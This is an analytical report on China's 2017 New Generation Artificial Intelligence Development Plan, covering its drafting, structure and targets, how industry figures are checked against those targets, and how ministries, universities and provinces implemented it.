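# China's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan: goals, targets and structure

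## What the plan is and how it is organised

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (AIDP) is the Chinese government's long-term plan for artificial intelligence. The State Council, China's cabinet, completed it on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. It aims to bring China to a world-leading level in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030, with interim goals for 2020 and 2025. It covers subjects ranging from machine-learning theory and computer chips to surgical robots, courtrooms, school lessons and military command. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, treat its release as the start of a period of heavy investment and minimal regulation, and date the top leadership's close attention to AI from the same year.

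*A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) is an instruction from the State Council, China's cabinet, to the rest of the administration. In the covering notice, the cabinet tells provincial governments, ministries and the institutions directly under it to "carefully implement" the plan. Unlike a statute, the plan contains no penalties and puts no enforceable duty on companies or citizens. The officials who receive it have to find most of the money and write the detailed measures themselves.

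China has since passed a law governing its five-year plans for the whole economy, but the AIDP is not one of those plans. The National People's Congress, the national legislature, adopted the law on 12 March 2026 (Xinhua, *China adopts law on national development planning*, 2026). Article 2 limits the law to the five-year plans, which the legislature examines and approves (text in Wei, *Law on National Development Plans*, 2026). Article 24 requires the drafters of national "special plans", the category that a plan for a single field most resembles, to follow the five-year plan. Article 30 requires the State Council to evaluate each five-year plan at its midpoint and publish the findings in some suitable form. The AIDP provides for reviews but has no clause on publishing them.

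### Where the plan came from

When work on the AIDP began, China already had a national AI plan, the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* of May 2016 (title as translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology). It was part of "Internet Plus", a campaign to bring internet technology into traditional industries. The plan ran only to 2018 and dealt mainly with products. Two of its nine projects concerned core technology and shared data and computing platforms, and the other seven covered smart homes, cars, drones and other unmanned systems, security equipment, terminals, wearables and robots. The plan projected that China's AI technology and industry would draw level internationally by 2018, with a market on the order of 100 billion yuan. A year later, the AIDP put parity at 2020. The 2016 plan had no chapter on law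 or ethics.

The AIDP began as a proposal from scientists, according to Li Meng, a vice minister at the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), who spoke at a State Council Information Office (2017) briefing the day after the plan's release. In July 2016 Xu Kuangdi and other academicians urged the leadership to launch a major research programme on AI. The leadership quickly agreed and decided to have a development plan as well. MOST, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state's economic planning agency) and the Chinese Academy of Engineering drafted the plan under Vice Premier Liu Yandong, with several hundred experts from academies, universities and companies. The Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest decision-making body, and the State Council then approved the text. This is an official account, and it does not cover which agency wrote which passage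 or what the agencies disagreed about.

The scientific ideas are easier to trace, and many appear to come from Pan Yunhe, an academician at the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Pan (2016), in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, argued that AI's earlier failures, such as Japan's 850-million-dollar "fifth-generation computer" project, came from a mismatch between the research and the information environment of its day. He argued that the internet, sensor networks and big data had since changed that environment and brought AI into a new stage, which China should plan for as soon as possible. Pan pointed to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. He recommended five research directions, and the same five are central to the AIDP. The label "new generation" also reflects his argument, as the five contrasts with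 older AI that Li Meng offered at the briefing match Pan's almost one for one.

China's leadership acted in 2017 partly for economic reasons. Singer and Sheehan describe the plan, alongside the Made in China 2025 industrial policy, as part of a search for new sources of growth. They add that Huawei and ZTE's progress in 5G mobile networks had strengthened official faith in state-led development. International rivalry also mattered. Li Meng told reporters that the plan was not meant to challenge any country, but its opening part describes AI as a new focus of international competition and refers to building a first-mover advantage for China.

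### The six parts in order

DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by Rogier Creemers, Graham Webster, Paul Triolo and Elsa Kania, gives the whole plan in English. The first of the plan's six parts describes the strategic situation and makes the case for acting. The drafters rank China second in the world for scientific papers and invention patents, and call it first-rate in speech and image recognition. They also write that China lacks major original results and trails the developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms, key equipment, high-end chips, materials, components and software. They add that its institutes and companies have not built an industrial ecosystem with international influence, and that the country has far fewer top specialists than it needs. At the briefing, Li Meng said the main lesson he drew from the big foreign firms was that they would pay any price for the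 best people.

Part two, the overall requirements, holds the guiding ideology, the targets for the three dates, a general scheme and four principles:

- **Technology-led:** long-term support for frontier research, in the hope of an early lead.
- **Systems layout:** a separate strategy for research, development, industry and commercial use, together with the socialist system's capacity to concentrate forces on large undertakings.
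- **Market-dominant:** companies choose the technical route and take the main part in setting product standards, while government plans, supports, regulates and writes the ethical rules.
- **Open-source and open:** sharing among companies, universities and users, exchange of technology between civilian and military bodies, and a part in research and governance abroad.

Concentrating forces and letting companies choose can pull in different directions. The drafters did not settle which should give way.

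Part three, which sets out six focus tasks, is by far the longest. In MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018), the analyst Matt Sheehan counted 6,704 English words in it, compared with 530 for the strategic objectives.

| Focus task | Scope | One item from it |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation system | Basic theory, shared technologies, platforms, talent | A knowledge graph (a network of linked facts) covering billions of entities |
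| Smart economy | New AI industries; AI in factories, farms, logistics, finance | Automated parcel sorting |
| Intelligent society | Schools, hospitals, elder care, courts, cities, public security | Surgical robots that work alongside doctors |
| Military-civilian integration | Exchange between civilian and defence research | AI support for command decisions and war-gaming |
| Infrastructure | Networks, data, computing power | 5G mobile networks |
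| Major research projects | The "1 + N" group of programmes | A new national megaproject on AI |

The plan's first task prioritises Pan's five directions. Big data intelligence turns large amounts of data into knowledge and decisions. Cross-media intelligence combines text, images, sound and video. Swarm intelligence pools the efforts of many people and machines over the internet, and Pan gives Wikipedia as an example. Hybrid intelligence joins human and machine in one system, and autonomous intelligence covers driverless vehicles, drones and unmanned factories. The task also includes advanced machine learning, computing modelled on the brain, and quantum computing for AI as longer-term research areas.

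The plan never names large language models, the text-trained systems behind ChatGPT and its Chinese rivals. Natural language processing comes last among its eight key technologies. The drafters wanted automatic language generation, unsupervised learning and computing engines for large-scale training, all of which such models would later need, but scattered them among dozens of other items. Singer and Sheehan's explanation is that Chinese leaders at the time understood AI through particular applications, such as speech recognition, industrial automation and computer vision for surveillance, and did not yet see the potential of generative models. China's later strength in language models therefore counts more towards the general goal of world-leading AI than towards any of the five favoured directions.

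The plan devotes only one paragraph to military-civilian integration, but the idea recurs elsewhere. Research institutes, universities, companies and the defence industry are to set up regular channels of communication. Civilian researchers are to join defence projects, and defence laboratories are to pass AI technology to civilian users. The research platforms under the first task must also be open to both sides.

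The plan organises state research in a "1 + N" structure. The "1" is a new megaproject for basic theory and widely shared technologies. The "N" stands for AI work in the state's other research programmes, including those for high-end chips and basic software, brain science, quantum computing, robotics and high-performance computing, as well as National Natural Science Foundation grants. The new project was thus meant to fill gaps and tie existing work together. At the briefing, Li Meng said that the leadership had added it to "Science and Technology Innovation 2030", a list of national megaprojects, raising their number from 15 to 16. He said government would pay for core and forward-looking research and leave the rest to companies, with local governments and venture capital also contributing.

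Part four of the State Council's *国务院关于印发新一代人工智能发展规划的通知* (2017), on resource allocation, promises more fiscal support but gives no sum. It relies on existing government investment funds, funds that leading companies are to set up, and private capital from angel investors to the stock market. The government already had a large investment system. Singer and Sheehan report that officials created an average of 238 new government venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and argue that what was new about the plan was that it directed this system at AI. The rest of part four covers research bases and foreign ties. Chinese AI companies are to buy firms and open laboratories abroad, and foreign ones are welcome to open research centres in China.

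Part five lists six "guarantee measures" meant to provide the conditions for AI to grow: laws and ethical norms, tax breaks and open public data, technical standards and patents, safety supervision, retraining for workers, and public education, including AI courses in primary and secondary schools.

Part six covers organisation. The top body is the leading small group for reform of the science and technology system, a party-state committee that coordinates ministries. It settles major questions and supervises the departments. MOST runs the megaproject with other ministries and houses a plan office that handles daily implementation. An advisory committee gives expert opinions. The plan also calls for annual assessments, a mid-term evaluation, and revisions as technology changes. It does not assign individual tasks to particular ministries; officials were to name the responsible units and set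 timetables afterwards.

The Ministry of Science and Technology launched the plan office and the advisory committee on 15 November 2017, according to Murphy's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*. The office drew its members from 15 ministries and commissions. Pan Yunhe became head of the committee, whose 27 members included 17 academicians and only five people from industry. Murphy found press reports of just one later event that the whole committee attended, in February 2019.

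### How specialists read it in 2017

In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), published with the English text, the four translators disagreed about how much the plan would matter. Creemers compared it to a list for Santa Claus, with many wishes but little on how to fulfil them "other than by throwing money at the problem". Unlike a Moon landing, which has one clear objective, the plan had hundreds. He thought some phrases were there only to placate parts of a bureaucracy that works by consensus. He still warned against dismissing the plan, because officials had spent real political capital on drafting it and would put considerable resources into carrying it out. He also thought foreign readers focused too much on world domination and too little on China's problems at home, such as the cost of health care in an ageing country.

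Triolo and Webster saw the plan as the work of the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), which was losing influence and had linked AI to nearly every other major science programme to stay relevant. MOST's role fits this reading fairly well, since it helped draft the plan and then housed the office that ran it. Triolo and Webster also argued that government scientists and planners were unlikely to lead in practice, because private companies held the data and could pay for the best people. They thought China would probably be among the leaders in several AI applications by 2030, perhaps without the plan making the difference.

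Kania took the text more literally. She found an extensive and detailed agenda, with sustained focus and significant funding, that might enable China to overtake the United States. Her claim about detail is the strongest, since the plan includes pages of research topics, but her claim about funding is the weakest because the plan gives no total. She was more guarded about military use, noting that moving breakthroughs between civilian and military settings would not necessarily be straightforward.

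Sheehan replied to Creemers six months later. He agreed that the plan resembled a wish list but argued that this was how it worked. Central planners had designed China's high-speed railways and state companies had largely built them, but private firms were driving AI, and Beijing could only encourage them. Ambitious mayors and governors could choose from the plan's long list of desirable applications, and the party's promotion system gave them a reason to do so. He expected tens of billions of dollars in waste and corruption. He also expected the method to serve the economic goals better than the scientific ones, because subsidies and public contracts can spread a proven technology, while more funding does not reliably produce fundamental breakthroughs.

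## The targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030, and how to check them

For each of its three dates, the plan sets a standard for technology, a minimum size for the "core" AI industry, a minimum size for the "related" industries that AI is supposed to stimulate, and a legal and ethical milestone.

| | By 2020 | By 2025 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Overall in step with advanced world levels | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications world-leading | Theory, technology and applications world-leading overall |
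| Role in the economy | An important new source of growth | The main driver of industrial upgrading | Visible results in the "intelligent economy" |
| Core industry | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| Related industries | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

To get from each core target to the next, the core industry would have to grow by about 22% a year from 2020 to 2025 and about 20% a year from 2025 to 2030. The related industries would have to grow by 38% a year in the first period but only 15% a year in the second. The plan contains no explanation of either growth path.

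### The core industry

Most official estimates come from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Xinhua reported that CAICT put the AI industry at 303.1 billion yuan in 2020, up 15.1% from 2019. That is twice the 2020 target. The growth rate implies about 263 billion yuan in 2019, so by this measure China met the target at least a year early.

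The core industry also reached its 2025 target early. An MIIT official said in February 2023 that it had passed 500 billion yuan, according to Xinhua. Global Times' *China's core AI industry poised to surpass 1 tln yuan this year* reported a CAICT estimate of more than 900 billion for 2024, up 24%. Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026) reported a figure of more than 1.2 trillion for 2025, given by the minister, Li Lecheng, in March 2026. That is three times the 2025 target and already above the 2030 one. Growth from 2020 to 2025 was roughly 32% a year, compared with 22% in the plan.

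The recent figures don't match exactly. A month before Li spoke, MIIT's figure for 2025 was only "exceeding 1 trillion", according to Xinhua's *China core AI industry scale exceeds 1 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). China Daily's *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (2026) reports a later CAICT estimate that the industry grew by 40% to more than 1.2 trillion. Growth of 40% from 900 billion in 2024 would give 1.26 trillion, and a 2025 total of 1.2 trillion would imply only 857 billion for 2024. These figures are all minimums, so they can all be true, though CAICT may also have revised its 2024 figure.

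Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025) puts the capital's core industry at nearly 350 billion yuan in 2024, or half the national total. This implies a national figure of about 700 billion yuan, which is well below CAICT's 900 billion but still far above the 2025 target.

In February 2023 Global Times cited a forecast by the China Center for Information Industry Development that the core industry would pass 600 billion yuan in 2026, growing at 24.8% a year. This probably isn't another official series, because both numbers exactly match an earlier forecast by the private research firm iResearch, which the centre may have repeated.

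iResearch's own estimates are much lower than CAICT's. iResearch's *2021年中国人工智能产业研究报告（Ⅳ）* (2022) put the core market at 158.5 billion yuan in 2020, which only just clears the target. For 2024, iResearch (2025) estimated 269.7 billion, less than a third of CAICT's figure. It had grown by 26.2%, slightly less than the firm expected. iResearch attributed the shortfall mainly to large models that did not fully meet customers' needs and cost a lot to build.

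On these numbers, the core industry needed to grow by 48% in 2025 to reach the target of 400 billion yuan. Even at CAICT's 40% growth rate, it would have reached about 378 billion, narrowly missing the target. China could still meet the 2030 target, since growth at the 2024 rate would take iResearch's figure to about 1.09 trillion yuan in 2030.

There is much less evidence for related industries, and there seems to be no official data series to compare with the targets. iResearch estimated them at 568.7 billion yuan in 2020, a little over half the target, and forecast 1.74 trillion for 2025, about a third of the target. Officials have kept the 2017 plan's target for 2030 but still have not published a starting figure. Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Zheng Shanjie, head of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC),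 predicted that AI-related industries would exceed 10 trillion yuan by the end of the 2026–30 five-year plan.

### What counts as the AI industry

CAICT and iResearch can differ by a factor of three because the plan defines neither category. The State Council's Chinese text describes related industries only as those that AI "drives" (带动), so iResearch had to define both categories itself. Its core covers products such as computer vision, speech technology, machine learning and AI chips, and its related industries cover the other hardware, software and services that customers buy to use them. For example, a company that buys a face-recognition system may also need cameras and servers. Under a looser reading of "drives", all of a car factory's output might count if the factory uses AI to inspect its paintwork.

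Counts of AI companies also vary by source. The Shenzhen AI Industry Association found 6,425 AI-related companies in China at the end of 2020, according to Synced's *Shenzhen AI Industry Association White Paper* (2021). MIIT's count for 2025 was lower, at about 6,200, despite five years of rapid growth. The association's estimate of the core industry's size in 2020, 325.1 billion yuan, was close to CAICT's, though.

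Statisticians have pointed out this problem for years. Peng, Peng and Chen wrote in *Research on Statistics and Accounting of Artificial Intelligence* that there was no common standard in China or abroad and that statistics lagged behind practice. More recently, Zhu, Geng and He still saw an "urgent need" for a monitoring system in *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry*. Geng works at the research institute of China's National Bureau of Statistics.

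The two groups would draw the industry's boundary differently. Peng and colleagues want its foundation layer to include only production directly tied to AI, leaving out conventional computer manufacturing, internet services and telecoms equipment. Zhu and colleagues start from 29 categories in China's standard industrial classification and count every company in them. These categories include chip design, basic software, the manufacture of chips and whole computers, internet platforms for everyday services, and digital content for games. They then search other companies' business descriptions for 110 keywords, such as "blockchain" and "database", and ask government departments to confirm the matches.

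A chip factory that makes parts for washing machines would therefore count as core AI under the second method but not the first. Zhu and colleagues applied their method to one unnamed region and found that revenue rose by 11.6% in 2024, while profit fell by 2.1% and the computing segment made a loss. CAICT's national figure grew about twice as fast as that revenue. One region is not enough evidence to be sure, but a broad definition may well make the industry appear larger and slower-growing.

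CAICT's own breakdown for 2025 gives a rough test of how much scope matters. Applications made up 55% of the total, the foundation segment 38%, and models and frameworks (the software tools for building models) only 7%. If the total is exactly 1.2 trillion yuan, the results are as follows:

| What counts as the core industry | Size in 2025 | Above the 2025 target? | Above the 2030 target? |
|---|---|---|---|
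| Everything in CAICT's total | 1,200 billion yuan | Yes | Yes |
| All but the foundation segment | 744 billion yuan | Yes | No |
| All but applications | 540 billion yuan | Yes | No |
| Models and frameworks only | 84 billion yuan | No | No |

So if either large segment is excluded, the industry still meets the 2025 target but has not yet met the 2030 one. Excluding applications is reasonable because the plan separates the core industry from the wider business that AI stimulates, and AI products for particular sectors could fall on either side. Based on CAICT's growth rates for each segment, the foundation segment also accounted for about half of the growth in 2025, so much of the recent boom may reflect spending on the equipment behind AI more than sales of AI itself.

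CAICT is now leading work on two industry standards, one to define the sector and one to identify AI companies. They will come too late to show what the drafters meant in 2017. CAICT, which measures the industry, also belongs to the ministry responsible for promoting it.

### Turnover and value added

The plan's targets are for "scale" (规模), which could mean several things. Zhu and colleagues measure operating revenue, and iResearch measures market size. CGTN's *MIIT minister* (2026) describes Li's 1.2 trillion yuan as "output value". None of these is value added, the measure used to calculate gross domestic product (GDP).

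Suppose a company makes a chip from scratch and sells it for 100 yuan to a robot maker, which sells the finished robot for 300 yuan. Their combined turnover is 400 yuan, but their combined value added is 300 yuan, because the robot's price already includes the chip. The more stages of production a definition covers, the more times the same chip is counted in total turnover. Zhu and colleagues' list includes chip designers, chip factories and computer makers, so it would be especially prone to this double counting.

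China's GDP in 2025 was 140.19 trillion yuan, according to NDRC (2026). If the 1.2 trillion yuan is turnover, the core AI industry directly contributed at most about 0.9% of GDP, because an industry's value added cannot exceed its turnover. That makes it hard to say that AI had become the "main driving force" of China's economic transformation by 2025, as the plan intended. AI could have a larger effect by making other industries more productive, but these figures do not measure that effect.

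To measure value added properly, Peng and colleagues propose a satellite account, a set of tables linked to the national accounts that would separate AI production from everything else. Without one, the yuan targets are best treated as a test of whether the industry grew quickly, which it did in every series.

### "The primary" centre or "one of the major" ones

The plan's best-known phrase is its aim for China to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, in DigiChina's translation. The state newspaper China Daily gave a milder version, "one of the major artificial intelligence innovation centers globally", in *人工智能规划(réngōngzhìnéng guīhuà): Artificial intelligence plan*. The Chinese is 世界主要人工智能创新中心, literally "world main AI innovation centre". Both translations are possible because Chinese has no articles and usually does not mark plurals, and 主要 can mean either "main" or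 "major".

China would have to overtake the United States and every other country to be the primary centre, but it would only need to belong to a small leading group to be one of the major centres.

The rest of the text favours the milder reading, though not decisively. The plan calls for "a number of" world-leading training bases and several world-leading companies, so "leading" can apply to more than one at once. It also calls for "important influence" in international research, which is a modest phrase if the goal is to come first. But it also calls for China to occupy the "commanding heights" of AI technology, which sounds more ambitious. DigiChina's English translation omits the word 总体 ("overall"), which comes before "world-leading" in the Chinese and allows for weaknesses in particular areas as long as the general level is high.

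The 2025 standard was even easier to meet, because it required only "some" technologies and applications to be world-leading, and the plan already described China's speech and visual recognition that way in 2017. The 2025 target also included major breakthroughs in basic theory, which were harder to achieve, but the plan gives no test for them.

### China's standing in late 2026

China's AI models are strong but probably not the strongest. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave first place to an American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. China does better with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Li said in March 2026 that China had ranked first in the world for downloads of open-source models over the previous year. Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo in December 2026 and promoted it as an American alternative to Chinese models, but the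 Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of it on two coding tests, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*. Downloads are good evidence of influence but weaker evidence of technical leadership, since people also choose models because they are free.

China has moved up in research output since 2017, when the drafters ranked it second for invention patents. By November 2025 it held 60% of the world's AI patents, according to a Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies report cited by Global Times. This share supports the claim to be a major centre, but it doesn't show how many of the patents matter or whether China now produces the original results in basic theory that the drafters said it lacked.

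Chips remain the clearest weakness. Domestic AI chips made up more than half of the market in Chinese data centres by the end of 2024, according to the analysis firm TrendForce, as reported by Global Times. But a larger market share does not mean the chips are as good as foreign ones or that there are enough of them.

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. The comparison covers only two sites and doesn't measure national totals, since a country's computing can be spread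 over many smaller centres.

A China Mobile executive quoted in an article published by the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) said China had 42 large computing clusters with a total capacity above 1,590 EFLOPS (one EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second) and was among the global leaders. In the same article, the academician Gao Wen said the supply was still insufficient as AI use grew.

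MIIT's agenda supports the same conclusion. On 2 December 2026 a senior official, Wei Wei, said the ministry would keep pushing for breakthroughs in high-end chips and underlying algorithms, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). Both were on the drafters' list of weaknesses nine years earlier. Wei also named brain-inspired intelligence as a frontier technology to prepare for, while the plan's goals include major breakthroughs in it by 2030.

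On this evidence, China is already one of the world's major AI centres, so it has met the milder version of the 2030 aim early, but it is not yet the primary one. Whether it is world-leading "overall" depends on how much weight is given to chips. They deserve a lot, because a shortage of computing power limits both research and use.

### From the size of the industry to its use

In August 2025 the State Council (2025) issued "AI Plus", a policy to spread AI through the economy, public services and government. Its main targets concern adoption. The "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035 China should have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society". The core industries should also grow rapidly by 2027, but the policy's statement of goals has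 no target in yuan.

These percentages are also not fully defined. The goals do not specify whether the 70% refers to people, households, companies or devices, or how often someone has to use an agent to count. Much of the 70% could come from new phones with built-in AI features. Wei said shipments of smart devices, including AI phones and computers, had passed 100 million in the first half of 2026.

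According to Li, more than 30% of manufacturers with annual turnover of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI by the end of 2025. CGTN reported this as 30% of manufacturing firms, without the size threshold, which would be a much stronger claim. In either version, a factory with one AI inspection camera counts the same as one that uses AI throughout.

The switch from measuring the industry's size to measuring how widely AI is used makes some sense. Companies can build data centres that stand partly idle, and widely used models can bring in modest revenue, especially when they are free to download. China's success with open-weight models therefore helps it meet the AI Plus targets more directly than the yuan targets of 2017.

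It does not replace the older targets, though. The 2017 plan also called for wide use of AI in manufacturing, medicine, cities, agriculture and defence by 2025, but set no percentages. Adoption by about three in ten larger manufacturers is real progress towards that, but most had yet to start. The State Council wants the intelligent economy to become "a major growth pole" by 2030, whereas the 2017 plan had expected the AI industry to be an important source of growth by 2020.

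## How ministries and provinces put the plan into practice

### The action plan of December 2017

MIIT wrote a three-year action plan, dated 12 December 2017, that was one of the first detailed measures under the AIDP. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) lists four tasks for the period to 2020. Companies were to develop smart products, strengthen the "core foundations" (sensors, AI chips and open-source software), bring AI into factories, and build support systems such as training data, technical standards and networks. The eight groups of smart products were connected vehicles, service robots, drones, medical imaging, face and video recognition, voice assistants, translation, and smart-home devices.

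Some of the goals are easy to check, such as the one for smart televisions to reach more than 90% of the market. Most of the goals for the best-known AI products lack a test, although they look just as precise. MIIT does not appear to have published results for these products, so the best clues to whether the goals were met come from the ones it set next, in its 2021 guide for applicants.

| Product | Goal for 2020 | Not specified | Goal for 2023 |
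|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Over 90% correct in complex, moving scenes | Number of faces on file; lighting and crowding | For 3D systems, under one false match in 10 million and under 5% false rejections |
| Chinese speech recognition | 96% on average across settings | Which settings, accents and noise levels | 98% |
| Chinese–English translation | Over 85% accuracy in both directions | What counts as an accurate translation | Over 90% for faithfulness and for fluency, with a focus on less common languages |
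| Cloud AI chips | 128 TFLOPS (16-bit) and over 1 TFLOPS per watt | Peak or sustained speed | 128 TFLOPS, using up to 400 watts for training chips and 75 watts for inference chips |

The higher speech goal suggests that officials thought companies had reached 96% or come close. It is weak evidence that they had, since a system can do very well on news read aloud and badly in a noisy restaurant. The newer goals for faces and translation are better defined, but they measure different things from the old ones.

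The chip goal is the clearest. A chip running at 128 TFLOPS (128 trillion calculations a second) had to use less than 128 watts. In 2021 MIIT asked for the same speed from training chips but allowed 400 watts, or 0.32 TFLOPS per watt. It kept a strict limit only for inference chips, which run trained models. The looser limit suggests that China's training chips had missed the efficiency goal, although some may have reached the speed goal.

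The speed targets then rose quickly. MIIT's task list for general-purpose AI set a target of more than 500 TFLOPS by 2025. The 2025 guide, *2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南*, sets the 2027 target at 90% or more of the 16-bit performance of the world's advanced training chips. That target will rise as foreign chips improve, so it is harder to hit but a better test of whether China is catching up.

### The medical-imaging goal

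By 2020, imaging software was to detect more than 95% of common diseases of the brain, lungs, eyes, bones, breasts, and heart and blood vessels, with a false-negative rate below 1% and a false-positive rate below 5%. If "detect" refers to sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software flags, the 95% target is redundant, because a false-negative rate below 1% already means a sensitivity above 99%.

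MIIT may have meant the share of all-clear results that are wrong. Suppose 10,000 people get a scan and 1% have the disease. Software with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate would give 9,410 all-clears, of which five, or about 0.05%, would be wrong. On this reading the 1% limit is almost meaningless, because software that never flagged anyone would be wrong only 1% of the time.

Even the stricter reading allows many false alarms. With 99% sensitivity, the software would correctly flag 99 of the 100 sick people but also 495 of the 9,900 healthy ones, so only one alarm in six would be right. In a specialist clinic where 20% of 10,000 patients had the disease, the same software would produce 1,980 true alarms and 400 false ones, so five in six would be right. It could therefore help in the clinic but be a burden in mass screening. The goal does not specify a setting or whose diagnosis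 counts as correct.

The winners of a later competition for AI medical devices included software that looks for aneurysms on CT scans and for bowel polyps in endoscopy images. The published list of winners names each product and the organisation behind it but gives no accuracy figures.

### From plan to project

In 2018 MIIT put the action plan's goals out to open competition, publishing tasks that organisations could apply to carry out. CSET's *Work Plan Unveiling the Key Tasks for Innovation* (2018) describes this as one of China's earliest national AI industrial policies. The competition covered 16 fields, plus a category for everything else.

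Companies, universities and institutes applied through a provincial industry department, a central state-owned company or a trade body. Expert panels could choose up to five applicants in each sub-field, weighing their technical strength and the industry's regional spread. Selected applicants who finished the work could ask for an evaluation by outside testers, and MIIT would then name up to three successful participants in each sub-field and promote their products.

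Outsiders would struggle to check the results because applicants reported their own current performance, set their own 2020 targets and described the test conditions themselves on MIIT's application forms, and the ministry kept these figures confidential. Some of the questions on the forms were good, though. Makers of surveillance systems had to state how many faces their system could hold on file, which matters because picking one face out of ten million is much harder than one out of a thousand.

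The work plan mentions no central grant. It encourages local governments to favour the chosen organisations when handing out matching funds and projects, so MIIT's contribution is mainly recognition and publicity.

The method has lasted, partly because MIIT can change the tasks without rewriting the AIDP. In 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, MIIT added large pre-trained models with at least 100 billion parameters, which the AIDP had not named. Its *关于组织开展2023年未来产业创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2023) covered general-purpose AI, humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse.

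The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) pays for research directly. According to CSET, the ministry's October 2018 call for the AI megaproject offered 870 million yuan for up to 39 projects, or about 22 million yuan each. According to Xinhua's *China promotes local AI pilot zones* (2020), vice minister Li Meng said 33 major AI projects started in 2019.

The first call of 2020, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, lists 22 topics, all within the AIDP's five favoured research directions. Only one topic focuses on understanding and generating text, although its goals include a general language model and human-level results on several tasks.

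The call's criteria are often more concrete than those in the action plan. A tumour-imaging system had to be tried on at least 3,000 cases in five top-tier hospitals, and doctors had to accept its advice more than 90% of the time. The acceptance rate measures trust more than accuracy, since doctors can accept bad advice. A system for marking handwritten schoolwork had to enter regular use in at least 100 schools. The call let researchers born from 1980 onwards propose their own criteria for open-ended work on machine-learning theory.

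MOST also appointed companies to run open innovation platforms, which share tools with other developers. Baidu's platform was for self-driving cars and iFlytek's was for speech. Li counted 15 platforms by May 2020. MOST also created pilot zones in cities, where local governments were to demonstrate technology, try out policies and run "social experiments". It created seven zones in 2019 and four more in March 2020, and planned about 20 by 2023, according to CSET's *China Creates National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zones*. A later finance paper, *Enterprise AI applications and stock price crash risk*, puts the total number of zones at 18.

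MIIT has 11 pilot zones of its own, which focus on applying AI in industry. Many large cities, including Beijing and Shanghai, belong to both schemes. Pilot-zone status brings some practical benefits. In the 2023 competition, for example, MIIT's zones could nominate up to three projects in each field on top of their province's quota.

### The universities

The Ministry of Education's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education* (2018) called for universities to create 100 "AI + X" majors, which combine AI with another subject, as well as 50 textbooks, 50 online courses and 50 AI schools or research centres by 2020. More than 30 experts from 26 universities spent nine months on the plan, according to the ministry's *MOE holds press conference to present action plan on promoting AI* (2018).

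The counts are a poor measure of quality. The textbooks were supposed to be "world-class", but the plan does not specify who would judge them. The ministry also promised more graduate places without giving a number.

Patents offer some evidence of what universities contribute. *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a research brief from Stanford University's SCCEI, finds that universities and state-owned companies are prominent in Chinese AI patenting alongside Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, while a few large private companies dominate in the United States. Investors value Chinese AI patents, including those held by universities and state companies, more highly than other patents, so they probably have real value. But Chinese inventors cite leading American research far more than Americans cite leading Chinese research, which suggests that China still depends on ideas from abroad.

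### The provinces

Local governments matter because they do much of China's public spending on science and technology. Their share rose from 48% in 2007–2011 to 59% in 2015–2016, according to Nesta, a British innovation foundation. By the end of 2018, more than 20 provinces had issued at least 30 AI policies.

Nesta added up the numerical local targets for the core AI industry and got 429 billion yuan by 2020, almost three times the national target of 150 billion. Xinhua put the industry at 68.6 billion yuan in 2018. From that base, meeting the national target required growth of about 48% a year, while meeting the combined local targets required about 150%.

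The outcome fell in between. CAICT's estimate for 2020 is 71% of the local total, and iResearch's narrower one is 37% of it.

Some local targets were unrealistic. Nesta points out that Sichuan's target was twice Beijing's, although Beijing had more than 20 times as many AI companies. Anhui may have derived its targets from the national plan. According to China Banking News, it wanted an AI industry worth 15 billion yuan by 2020 and a further 100 billion yuan in related sectors, each exactly a tenth of the national target.

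Local methods vary more than the targets do:

- **Anhui** publishes problems that local organisations want solved, with a sum attached to each. *2025年度安徽省人工智能场景创新项目榜单* includes a 57-million-yuan upgrade of an open-pit mine and a 5-million-yuan system to help diagnose stomach cancer.
- **Shanghai** runs its own version of MIIT's competition. Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于开展2025年新一代通用人工智能创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025) covers five fields, including AI for robots and for science.
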